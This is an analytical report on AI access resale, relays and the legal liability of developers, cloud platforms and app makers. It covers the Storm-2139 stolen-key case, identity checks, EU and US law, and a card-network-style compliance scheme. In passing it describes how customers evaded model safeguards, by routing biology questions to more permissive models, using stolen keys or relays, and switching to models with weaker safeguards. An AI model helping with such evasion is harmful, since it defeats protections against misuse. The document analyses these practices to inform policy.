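Swapping models can also help customers get round a developer's safety rules. Anthropic says the operator of the life scientists' platform changed its software to send biology questions to more permissive models, so that users would avoid Claude's refusals. Anthropic's classifiers can't assess requests that aren't sent to Claude.

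### Storm-2139 and stolen Azure keys

Resellers can also sell access through honest customers' accounts. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that in late July 2024 Microsoft discovered someone using customers' Azure OpenAI keys to generate forbidden content. Thieves had collected the keys from public websites.

Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. According to Information Security Buzz, some members built the tools, others distributed them, and users generated the content. The group also resold access to the stolen accounts. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* lists nonconsensual intimate images of celebrities among the results.

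Microsoft ran the service, so it could detect the forbidden content, but its account records named the customers whose keys had been stolen rather than the people using them. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. In its amended complaint, Microsoft says it identified the first defendant through its own investigation and discovery, the legal process for obtaining evidence in a lawsuit.

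In February 2025, Microsoft named four people in its lawsuit over abuse of its AI services. They were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Candid.Technology's *Microsoft starts naming miscreants in its AI service abuse lawsuits* reports that Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States without naming them publicly. By then, a court order had allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on.

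The lawsuit identified people and took away part of their infrastructure, which account bans can't do. But it took about seven months from the first detection to identify them. Damages would be hard to collect from someone in Iran, so the threat of having to pay probably deters such people less than the loss of their anonymity. Such a lawsuit makes sense against the organisers of a large operation, but it would be far too slow and expensive to use against each of 80,000 relays.

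### Ownership rules and identity checks

Developers have also tried to stop resellers from getting accounts. On 5 September 2025, Anthropic barred any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Until then, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could be a customer. The blog gogoduck912 repeats an estimate that the rule costs Anthropic in the "low hundreds of millions" a year.

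The rule works only if someone finds out who owns the customer. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), summarising a *Financial Times* report, describes Chinese companies that used Microsoft's cloud through foreign subsidiaries. It also reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal Claude subscriptions. An ownership check on companies can't catch an employee who signs up as an individual.

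IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reports that resellers get business contracts from Anthropic or AWS through shell companies, which they create in the United States, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. IANS took this from a South Korean newspaper's account of reporting by The Information, so the claim is third-hand. It is still plausible, because Anthropic found that MiniMax had also used a shell company.

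When a shell company signs up with AWS, AWS is in the best position to ask who owns it. But the rule restricting sales to Chinese-controlled companies is Anthropic's, and Anthropic says no other leading AI company has one like it. AWS would have to investigate a customer's owners before selling it Anthropic's models, but could sell it many other models without asking.

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Anthropic can require this when it detects signs of resale or use from a barred country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most honest users, but a reseller that avoids suspicion may never be checked.

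An identity check also verifies only the account holder. If a real person passes the check and then lets a relay use the account, Anthropic has a genuine name but doesn't know who is sending the requests. A genuine name is still more useful than a false one, because Anthropic can refuse that person another account and investigators have someone to question.

### Shared warnings

Companies can make bans more effective by sharing what they learn. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators, such as patterns that identify a reseller's accounts, with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. Team Cymru has given the relay addresses it found to the affected AI companies.

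Comparing accounts across clouds addresses the main weakness of checking each cloud separately, because an account that looks harmless on AWS may be using the same relay as hundreds of banned accounts elsewhere. Internet addresses are easy to change, however. A payment method or a company's owner is harder to replace, but a wrong match could get an innocent customer banned from several services.

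Anthropic also tries to trace relay accounts to the organisation behind them, so that it can act against all of them together. Alibaba lost little time when only its first pool of accounts was banned, because it switched to a second pool.

### Police action in China

*China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about relays on 8 June 2026, citing fears of privacy breaches and illegal data trading. Anthropic's findings suggest the ministry had grounds for concern. Moonshot had secretly sent Claude almost 300,000 of its customers' requests in ten days, some containing login details from major Chinese companies.

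Later that month, *AI中转站，面临整治“风暴”* (2026), an article from the state news agency China News Service, described a clean-up "storm" in its headline. The evidence of police action is weaker. The Epoch Times' *中共封杀海外AI中转站 运营者称遭警察传唤* (2026) reported in August that several relays had stopped or reduced access to foreign models. It cited screenshots of a group chat in which an operator said that police in Hangzhou had summoned and penalised him, and had set a deadline for removing unlicensed platforms. The Epoch Times is strongly opposed to the Chinese government, and screenshots are easy to fake.

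If there was a crackdown, it had not closed the market by autumn. In October, The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quoted an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to American models. Chinese police have power over these sellers that Anthropic and AWS lack. But the police aim to protect Chinese data, so they may have little interest in enforcing an American company's usage policy, especially if Chinese labs benefit from violations.

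### Whether higher costs deter

Qian argues that controls such as location blocks, phone verification and identity checks have each created a market for getting around them. These markets also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. Some brokers pay people in poor countries to lend their identities, and criminals can reuse the same faces and documents for financial fraud. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a LessWrong post, similarly calls cheap resale the natural result of the bans.

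The case for controls is that a market with higher costs should have fewer customers. A hypothetical example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose each account gives a reseller usage worth $40 a day at official prices, and the reseller's only cost is getting the account. It has to recover that cost before the developer bans the account. The table gives the lowest price it can charge and still break even, as a share of the official price.

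| Cost of each account | Banned after 10 days | Banned after 5 days | Banned after 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| $42, with an identity check | 10.5% | 21% | 105% |

The extra $30 is close to the highest price Qian reports for stolen or purchased iris scans in a similar black market. If bans take ten days, the identity check more than triples the reseller's lowest price, but customers still get a discount of almost 90%. If bans take one day, the reseller has to charge more than the developer does. Identity checks are therefore much more useful to a developer that also detects resale quickly.

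How many customers would leave depends on their alternatives. According to the LessWrong post, well-regarded relays charged $7.50 per million output tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) for Claude Opus 4.8, while Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost $4.20. If those prices are typical, a programmer would have a much cheaper legal alternative if the relay price doubled. Customers who need the best American model might pay more than the official price, because they can't buy it officially.

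Distillation should be more sensitive to cost than most misuse, since Alibaba's campaign needed over 151 million exchanges. Some evidence suggests that obstacles work, though they can also move the problem to other models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills because Fable's safeguards made the results worse. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

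Higher prices are least likely to deter someone who needs only a few answers. The orthopoxvirus application took about an hour, and a customer with a dangerous project would hardly notice if an hour's access cost ten times as much. For such users, safeguards in the model matter more than the price of an account. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked every exchange related to another grant application, which proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, even though the request came from the covert platform.

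Qian's objection is therefore strongest for rare, severe misuse and weakest for campaigns that need millions of requests. Even with such campaigns, a developer has to consider the harm to people whose identities the market exploits. It could reduce that harm by requiring strict identity checks only for the most dangerous capabilities, so that ordinary programmers have less reason to buy someone else's identity. After its biology investigations, Anthropic similarly concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

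## How law and contracts divide liability now

Someone who loses money to a scam run through a relay may never learn who wrote the message, and a scammer who is identified may be unable to pay. The victim then has to seek compensation from the companies in the supply chain. Those companies have mostly agreed who reimburses whom if a victim sues one of them, but it is much less certain that a victim could win.

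### Who reimburses whom

In AI contracts, suppliers and customers indemnify each other. The parcel company promises to cover AWS's and Anthropic's losses from its users' misuse, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google offer to defend paying customers against certain claims that a model's output infringes copyright. The parcel company could ask for this defense if its delivery assistant unexpectedly reproduced a copyrighted poem.

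This roughly separates faults in the product from abuse of it, but the developers' promises generally cover only intellectual property. If the scammer succeeded because Claude was unusually easy to jailbreak, the parcel company would probably still owe the indemnity.

Standard cloud and AI contracts also cap what one party can owe the other, commonly at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose the parcel company pays AWS $12,000 a year. If a fault at AWS cost it $200,000, it could recover at most $12,000, and perhaps nothing if the entire loss was lost profits, which these contracts usually exclude. Many contracts exempt indemnities from the cap, so the parcel company could owe AWS far more than $12,000 over one customer's scam.

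A liability cap binds only those who agreed to it, so it doesn't limit what an injured outsider can claim. But outsiders can't rely on the contract's promises either. In *Bouck v. Meta*, people who had lost money through scam investment ads on Facebook argued that Meta's terms, which forbid such ads, amounted to a promise to keep them off the site. A federal judge in California rejected this argument in March 2026, according to *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. The judge read the terms as requiring users not to post scams, and found that Meta had never promised concrete steps against them.

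A court would probably treat Anthropic's ban on phishing the same way. The ruling also gives companies a reason to keep their public commitments vague, since a specific promise to check every account would be easier to enforce.

### The EU's AI Act

European law has more detailed rules for the supply chain, although most of them concern safety duties rather than compensation. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sorts the companies that the Act regulates into four roles: developing general-purpose models, fine-tuning them, building them into a product, and using the product professionally. The parcel company would have the last two roles. A cloud platform that only sells access to someone else's model doesn't clearly fit any of them.

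Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires model developers to document their models and give companies that build on them the information those companies need to meet their own duties. Under Article 55, developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act ties this category to training runs above 10^25 calculations. Teichmann counts malware and help with chemical weapons among the dangers that a developer can foresee, so the duty to assess and reduce risk covers deliberate misuse.

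Under Article 25, another company takes over a provider's duties for a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the parcel company used its assistant to rank applicants for driving jobs, it would take on those duties. A customer who uses the assistant for fraud doesn't trigger the article, because writing scam messages isn't on the Act's list of high-risk purposes.

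Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, warned that the draft Act assumed a simple chain with one provider and one user. They also noted that it left out end users, the people who interact with a system but didn't put it into service. The final Act added rules for general-purpose models, but it still works mainly through companies.

Liability is harder to divide when a company fine-tunes another developer's model. Bertuzzi (2024), in *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down*, reported that a late addition to the Act's preamble could pass some of a developer's duties to any company that alters its model, in proportion to the change. He doubted that the EU's AI Office could monitor so many companies, and expected it to investigate them only after something went wrong. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission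 eased the problem by suggesting that a company becomes a model provider only if its changes use more than about a third of the original training computation, which few app developers will approach.

Under the EU AI Act, professional users of high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months, which would help investigators trace an abuser. That duty doesn't apply to a delivery assistant. Regulators can fine companies that break the Act, but the money doesn't go to victims. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concerned the timing and burden of the Act's duties and offered victims no new right to damages.

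### Defects, hosting and a withdrawn directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets victims claim compensation from manufacturers for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the developer of a model that runs inside someone else's app.

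Deliberate misuse doesn't automatically defeat such a claim. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability for an injury by blaming a stranger who exploited a security flaw in its product. But the victim has to prove that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect. That is hard to prove when a scammer has a model write a polite message about a held parcel, because the model is working as intended.

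The directive also covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction of data that the victim didn't use for work. It doesn't cover money handed to a scammer, because that is a purely financial loss. A child hurt after following a talking toy's instructions for lighting matches would have a much better claim.

The Digital Services Act covers illegal content whether or not a product is defective. A company that stores material for its users isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it removes the content promptly once it finds out. The Act forbids a general duty to monitor. Unlike platforms in some early American cases, a host doesn't lose its protection by voluntarily looking for illegal content.

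However, the protection covers information that users provide, and a model's answer is partly the work of the company that runs it. In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction over false statements about two publishers in Google's AI search summaries. The court held that the summaries were Google's own content, according to a report on Techdirt's *liability* page. Google had published those summaries itself, whereas the customer in the parcel example asked for the message and then sent it, so a court could reach a different result. It would also have to decide whether the message was the parcel company's content, AWS's or Anthropic's.

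In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people suing for negligence. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI output behind the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so victims of fraud still depend on each country's negligence law.

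| EU law | Deliberate misuse by a user | Money for victims |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models must reduce the risk | None; regulators can impose fines |
| Product Liability Directive | Relevant only if a defect also caused the harm | Yes, but not for purely financial loss |
| Digital Services Act | Protects hosts that don't know about illegal content | Mostly limits claims under other laws |
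| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Would have made carelessness easier to prove | Would have supported claims under national law |

### American courts and companies that serve wrongdoers

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so a victim would probably start with the general rule against aiding and abetting. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2023) made that rule hard to use against technology companies. Relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew the Islamic State used their services and did too little to remove the group.

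The Court ruled for the companies. Aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, and the companies had treated the group like their billions of other users. The justices found no general duty to cut off customers discovered using a service for illegal purposes.

The opinion leaves some room for claims against AI companies. A court weighs how much a company helped against how much it knew, so direct help requires less proof of knowledge. A model that writes a scam message helps more directly than a site that displays a video. The Court also suggested that some suppliers sell "such dangerous wares" that providing them to a terrorist group could amount to aiding an attack. It cited an older case about a distributor that mailed one buyer far more morphine than normal. Knowingly selling an advanced hacking model to a criminal gang might be comparable,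 but selling a delivery company access to Claude is not.

*Taamneh* interpreted a terrorism statute, and Justice Jackson warned in a concurring opinion that the general principles in the decision might not carry over to other areas of law. Three years later, though, the Court took an even narrower view of liability for copyright infringement.

*Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) arose from a suit by record companies against Cox, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers. Over roughly two years, the record companies' monitoring firm sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used to share music illegally. Cox issued warnings and suspensions, and subscribers risked termination after 13 notices. The record companies pointed out that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. Cox replied that its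 warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the lower court's ruling against Cox. It held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can show this intent by proving that the provider either encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. A provider isn't liable merely because it knew about infringement and failed to stop it.

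All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, objected to the majority's reasoning. A 1998 law protects internet providers from some copyright claims if they have a policy of terminating repeat infringers. Sotomayor argued that the new rule makes this protection pointless, because a provider could now ignore infringement with no realistic risk of liability. The majority answered that the 1998 law was meant to create defences, not liability. Sotomayor is right about the incentives, whichever side reads the statute better. A legal defence can encourage monitoring only if providers would otherwise risk liability, just as Mastercard's reduced fines work because acquirers would otherwise owe more.

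According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the *Cox* decision will probably make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' copyright infringement. Companies have started to use the decision in court, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) mentions early rulings involving the chipmaker Nvidia and the social network X. In July, the image-generation company Midjourney argued that *Cox* defeats film studios' claim that the company contributed to its users' infringement, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

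Cloud platforms might still be liable for copyright infringement under the theory of vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and could have supervised the infringer. The appeals court rejected this theory in Cox's case because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling. AWS charges by use, so it earns more from every infringing request. A copyright owner would still have to show that AWS could supervise the infringer.

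### What a company knows about its customer's customers

Sotomayor's opinion also discusses a problem that arises with AI resellers. Some of Cox's customers are smaller internet providers with thousands of subscribers of their own. Sotomayor compared them to the distributors in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, a 2025 case in which Mexico sued American gun makers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The gun makers sold to distributors, which sold to dealers, and some dealers sold illegally. The Court rejected the claim partly because Mexico hadn't plausibly shown that the makers knew which dealers were responsible. Similarly, Cox couldn't tell who was infringing behind a smaller provider's connection, so Sotomayor concluded that Cox hadn't intended to help that person.

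On this reasoning, a cloud platform is safer when its reseller tells it nothing. Safety identifiers could then increase OpenAI's legal risk. If an app labels each user's requests, OpenAI can know that a particular user keeps breaking the rules, knowledge that Cox lacked. OpenAI could reduce the risk by blocking that user promptly, but a company that never asked for labels wouldn't have the problem. Only two justices joined this opinion, which concerns copyright, but it relies on the same aiding-and-abetting principles that a fraud victim would have to use.

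### Whether Section 230 covers a model's words

American internet companies have a further defence in Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for information supplied by "another information content provider". If someone posts a fake delivery notice on Facebook, the victim generally can't hold Facebook liable as its author. But the law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, explains that this definition doesn't neatly fit the user, the developer or the model, since the user asks for the text without writing it.

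*Bouck* is the closest case so far to the delivery scam. Scammers had allegedly used a Meta tool that generates new text and images from an advertiser's message. The judge held that Section 230 didn't protect Meta at this stage, because Meta had created the false language, even though the scammers had inspired it. The same day, the judge dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads.

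The *Bouck* judge also rejected Meta's argument that it hadn't known about the scam because software had reviewed the ads. The judge wrote that Meta had chosen automated review and couldn't use that choice to claim ignorance. By the same reasoning, an ignored classifier alert on Bedrock could become evidence against AWS. Eric Goldman's blog criticises the judge for barely examining what it means for a machine to "know" something. The criticism matters for any service that scans millions of requests, because most of its alerts will be false.

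The judge nevertheless dismissed *Bouck* in June 2026 because a federal securities statute bars this kind of claim under state law. The statute applied because the plaintiffs had argued that Meta helped to write the ads, which made their case one about false statements that led people to buy shares. Another judge used the same reasoning against two related lawsuits in July. Victims of a parcel scam wouldn't face that obstacle because they bought no shares.

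Other rulings are mixed. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe Not the Posts* cites a 2024 decision that a site keeps its Section 230 protection when it uses generative AI only to moderate content. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) finds courts increasingly reluctant to dismiss AI cases early under Section 230. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objects that the law's main value was ending weak cases before they became expensive.

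AWS could argue that Claude's words come from Anthropic's model and the parcel company's customer, so AWS is only the host. A victim would reply that AWS runs the model that produced those words. Even if AWS lost Section 230's protection, the victim would still have to prove the underlying claim, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

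Lawyers have therefore started to treat chatbots as badly designed products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the family of a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot argued that the chatbot was defective, and the judge doubted that a model's output was speech. When a radio host sued OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT, the company won in 2025 without invoking Section 230. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court relied on warnings to users that ChatGPT makes mistakes and on OpenAI's efforts to reduce those mistakes. Such warnings don't help someone who receives a fake delivery notice written by a chatbot, because the scammer won't include them.

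### California's law on deepfake pornography

California has made suppliers responsible for one kind of misuse. AB 621, in force since January 2026, covers services whose main purpose is to create sexually explicit fakes of real people, and companies that knowingly or recklessly help them. If a company receives evidence that it is keeping such a service running and doesn't stop within 30 days, the law presumes it is in violation. Both the people depicted and public prosecutors can sue.

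A cloud platform or payment processor that gets a notice under AB 621 has a deadline and a financial reason to meet it. Civitai's payment processor acted without such a notice and never had to justify its reasons in court. AB 621 is also narrower than a card network's brand rules, because it concerns consent and sexual imagery and does not cover depictions of guns or hypnosis.

The same method would work less well for the parcel scam. A host can identify a site that sells fake nudes by looking at it, but a delivery assistant is a lawful product with one dishonest customer. AB 621 doesn't apply to a general-purpose app that someone occasionally abuses. A host might also argue that Section 230 overrides the state law, and Congress could pass a new law that overrides it.

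The White House wants Congress to limit laws of this general kind. Its March 2026 National Policy Framework recommends that states "should not be permitted to penalize AI developers" for what third parties unlawfully do with their models, as quoted in Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*. Tran notes that the framework would still let states enforce their existing fraud and consumer protection laws. It isn't clear whether states could enforce a law like AB 621 against a cloud supplier that also develops models.

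### Proposals to make clouds identify customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. The department didn't finalise the rule before the Biden administration ended, and a proposed rule isn't legally binding. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025.

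Even if finalized, the rule would have covered model access only indirectly. It was aimed at customers who rent computing power to run their own software, which sending a prompt to Claude doesn't involve. But one AWS account gives access to both rented computing power and Claude through Bedrock, so the identity check would have covered many Bedrock customers, though not the end users of their apps.

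The Remote Access Security Act has made more progress. The House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Commerce Department doesn't currently treat cloud computing as an export. The bill would let it require licences for remote use of controlled technology, such as advanced chips, and penalise violations. Latham & Watkins reported that the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee after the House vote. It was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

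That bill could stop a Chinese lab from renting American chips to train on answers it had taken from Claude, but it isn't designed to stop the lab from collecting those answers through a relay. The White House addressed distillation itself in an April 2026 memo. The US agencies' September report identifies six Chinese companies for cloud platforms to look for, but it doesn't require the platforms to check whether a new customer is a front for one of the six.

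### Who would pay for one fraud

Suppose the parcel company's dishonest customer sends the fake delivery notice to thousands of strangers, and 200 of them lose $500 each, or $100,000 in total. Suppose also that the police find the scammer, who has $20,000 left, and that the parcel company could pay $30,000 before it went bankrupt. AWS and Anthropic could easily pay the full amount.

| Legal route | Who might pay the victims | Amount |
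|---|---|---|
| The companies' contracts | Nobody | $0 |
| EU AI Act | Nobody; any fine goes to the state | $0 |
| EU product liability | Nobody, because the loss is purely financial | $0 |
| Fraud claim against the scammer | The scammer | $20,000 |
| US aiding and abetting | Probably no company, unless it knew much more | $0 extra |
| Negligence, in the US or an EU country | Any company that a court finds careless towards the victims | $0 to $80,000 extra |
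| California's AB 621 | Nobody, because there is no sexual imagery | $0 |

A negligence claim is the victims' only realistic way to recover more than $20,000. They have some hope because the judge in *Bouck* let a negligence claim proceed on the ground that Meta had allegedly done more than fail to act. But courts are often reluctant to make a company pay strangers for purely financial losses, and these victims would also have to find out that the message came from the parcel company's assistant. Most likely, they will bear the other $80,000 themselves.

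Suppose a bank told AWS about the scam after the first 50 victims, and AWS did nothing while another 150 lost money. Under *Taamneh*, continuing to serve the parcel company still wouldn't normally make AWS an accomplice. In the EU, a host that ignores such a warning can lose the Digital Services Act's protection from liability for illegal material it stores, but the victims would still need a national law that makes AWS liable.

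Under the economic theory of residual liability, the answer is different because it depends on whether making someone pay would prevent the next fraud at a reasonable cost. Suppose the parcel company could monitor its chats for $3,000 a year, and this would cut the yearly chance of such a fraud from 10% to 4%. The victims' expected yearly losses would fall by 6% of $100,000, or $6,000, so monitoring would be worthwhile. But the company would save nothing by monitoring if it expected never to pay for those losses.

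Making the parcel company liable for the missing $80,000 wouldn't give it enough reason to monitor. It can pay only $30,000, so monitoring would save it 6% of that, or $1,800, which is less than monitoring costs.

Now suppose that AWS is liable for the $80,000 and recovers what it can through the indemnity. The parcel company still saves $1,800 by monitoring, but AWS also saves 6% of the remaining $50,000, or $3,000. Together they save $4,800, which is more than the $3,000 that monitoring costs. AWS could make monitoring a condition of service or offer a $1,500 discount for it, and the discount would leave both companies better off. The contract already includes the indemnity, but the law doesn't impose the liability that AWS would pass on through it.

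If only half the victims could trace their loss to the assistant, the joint saving would fall to $2,400 and monitoring would no longer pay for itself.

### Arguments for moving liability

Model developers have the most control over how a model behaves. Teichmann argues that duties should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. A developer such as Anthropic scores highly on all four for dangers that don't depend on the app. It trains the model, can test it for known kinds of abuse, earns money from its use and employs specialists. If Claude were unusually willing to write malware, no app developer could fix that as easily as Anthropic could.

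The case for liability is weaker when a user has worked hard to get around good safeguards. Reason quotes a legal scholar, Miers, who finds liability "hard to justify" in that situation. Liability for a fake delivery notice is even harder to justify, because the developer's safeguards may have nothing to detect, and Anthropic doesn't normally see the text on Bedrock. Tran adds that faulty design is often hard to distinguish from user misconduct when a product's output depends on both.

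Liability based on control can also reward a developer for giving up control. Teichmann explains that the AI Act relaxes some duties for openly released models because their developers can't supervise later use. If courts took the same approach to damages, a company could reduce its liability by publishing a model that nobody can switch off. A court could avoid this by asking what the developer should have foreseen before release.

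Members of Congress disagree about how much liability AI companies should bear. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, are preparing more liability bills. A law that applied only to developers would not change cloud platforms' incentives.

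Cloud platforms can pay damages, can cut off an account within minutes, and hold the text and billing records for models they host. In the fraud example, liability works best when AWS bears it and can recover from the parcel company. However, AWS might drop customers instead of supervising them. Even with monitoring, the parcel company would cost AWS 4% of $50,000, or $2,000 a year, in expected damages. If AWS earned less than that from the account, it would do better to close it, much as banks drop lawful merchants in risky trades.

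The Supreme Court raised a broader objection in *Taamneh*, that liability for merely knowing about wrongdoing would make every communications company answer for every crime its customers commit. California and the EU partly meet this objection by making liability depend on specific knowledge or notice. Responding to a clear warning about one customer is manageable. But notices can be wrong or malicious, and a platform that risks damages only for ignoring them has a reason to cut off the customer without investigating. Notice also does nothing for people harmed before the company receives it.

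App developers are best placed to foresee misuse when the danger depends on the product. A parcel company that offers an AI assistant, for example, should realise that a scammer would want delivery notices in its style, and it could limit the assistant to a few fixed tasks. Making the company liable for carelessness gives it a reason to set those limits before anyone is hurt. But many app developers could pay only a fraction of a large loss, and some know little about the model they rely on. Engler and Renda recommended that the EU discourage companies from building high-risk systems on models they can access only through another company's service, because they can't fully observe or control those models.

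That advice would rule out much of the present market if lawmakers applied it to every app. A more modest rule would hold app developers responsible for what they can control, such as logins, limits on what the app does and how they respond to abuse reports. The parcel company would then be liable if it had let anonymous visitors write unlimited messages to strangers, but not if someone had found a new way to jailbreak Claude.

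## What a card-network style programme for AI access would need

A careless app developer can be sued only after somebody has been hurt. Model developers could impose similar duties by contract before anyone is hurt, as Visa and Mastercard do with banks. No AI company runs a full programme of this kind, but several parts of one are already in use, and Congress is considering a bill that would affect another part.

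### Who would play which role

| Card payments | AI access | In the parcel example |
|---|---|---|
| Card network | Model developer | Anthropic |
| Acquirer | Cloud platform | AWS |
| Payment facilitator | Reseller or app developer | The parcel company |
| Merchant | Customer of the reseller or app | The person using the delivery assistant |

Anthropic would write the rules and hold AWS responsible for the companies AWS supplies. AWS would check those companies, which would check their own customers.

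The comparison with card networks fails in several places, most seriously because AI has no equivalent of a chargeback to reveal harm. The number of breaches that AI companies count therefore depends on how hard they look.

Model developers also set different rules, such as Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies. AWS would therefore answer to many developers, each acting as a separate card network, and one developer could ban a reseller that another still accepts. Some companies also hold several roles. Google, for example, develops its own models and supplies Anthropic's, so it would be policing resellers on behalf of a competitor.

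Prompts are more sensitive than payment records. A card network can judge a merchant largely from amounts, dates and complaints. To confirm that someone misused an AI model, a person or a program usually has to read the conversation, which may contain medical or legal secrets. A reseller that wanted to contest a finding of misuse might have to show its customers' conversations to the company that accused it.

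### Registration and user identifiers

Card networks make banks register merchants in risky trades. The closest equivalent is OpenAI's approval rule for companies that give third parties direct access to its models. OpenAI typically goes further with large partners, negotiating custom contracts to secure compliance and "safety at scale", according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026).

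OpenAI also registers users of its specialised hacking models. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI approves a particular person or service for a particular project, model and product. Customers approved for the programme's basic level must apply separately to use its specialist models. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a customer must also list the internet addresses its requests will come from, so a stolen key would be of little use from anywhere else.

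A registration requirement would make relays easier to ban even though they won't register, because carrying other people's requests without registering would itself be a breach. AWS could then act on the pattern of traffic without having to prove that any one request was harmful.

A registered reseller would also have to send a code for each end user, which OpenAI currently leaves optional. Vercel sends the code to whichever company serves the request, so for a Claude model on Bedrock it goes to AWS. Anthropic would see it only if AWS passed it on, so a programme would have to require AWS to do so. OpenAI warns that codes don't carry over between sessions or between its interfaces, so a developer has to send the same code each time. The developer can then have warnings about a user sent directly to its own investigators or support staff.

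### Setting a misuse threshold

OpenAI already acts when an organisation repeatedly reaches "high thresholds" of risk, but its guide gives no numbers, so a reseller can't tell how close it is to losing access. A published limit would be fairer in principle, but it is difficult to choose one because confirmed misuse is rare.

Suppose the limit is 5 confirmed breaches per million requests. An honest reseller handles a million requests a month, and its true long-run rate is 2 per million. In some months it will have no breaches, and in others it will have four or five through bad luck. If breaches occur independently, the chance of five or more in a month is

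1 − *e*⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2 + 2³/6 + 2⁴/24) = 1 − 0.947 = 0.053.

So the reseller meets or exceeds the limit in about 5% of months, and the chance that it does so at least once in a year is 1 − 0.947¹², or about 48%. A reseller with the same true rate and 10 million requests a month would average 20 breaches a month and need 50 to reach the limit, which would happen by chance in fewer than one month in a million.

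The problem is worse for a smaller reseller, because a single breach in 100,000 monthly requests is a rate of 10 per million. The table shows the chance that an honest reseller reaches the limit at least once in a year, depending on how long the programme counts requests before judging the reseller.

| Requests a month | Judged monthly | Judged quarterly | Judged yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 91% | 41% | 4% |
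| 1 million | 48% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
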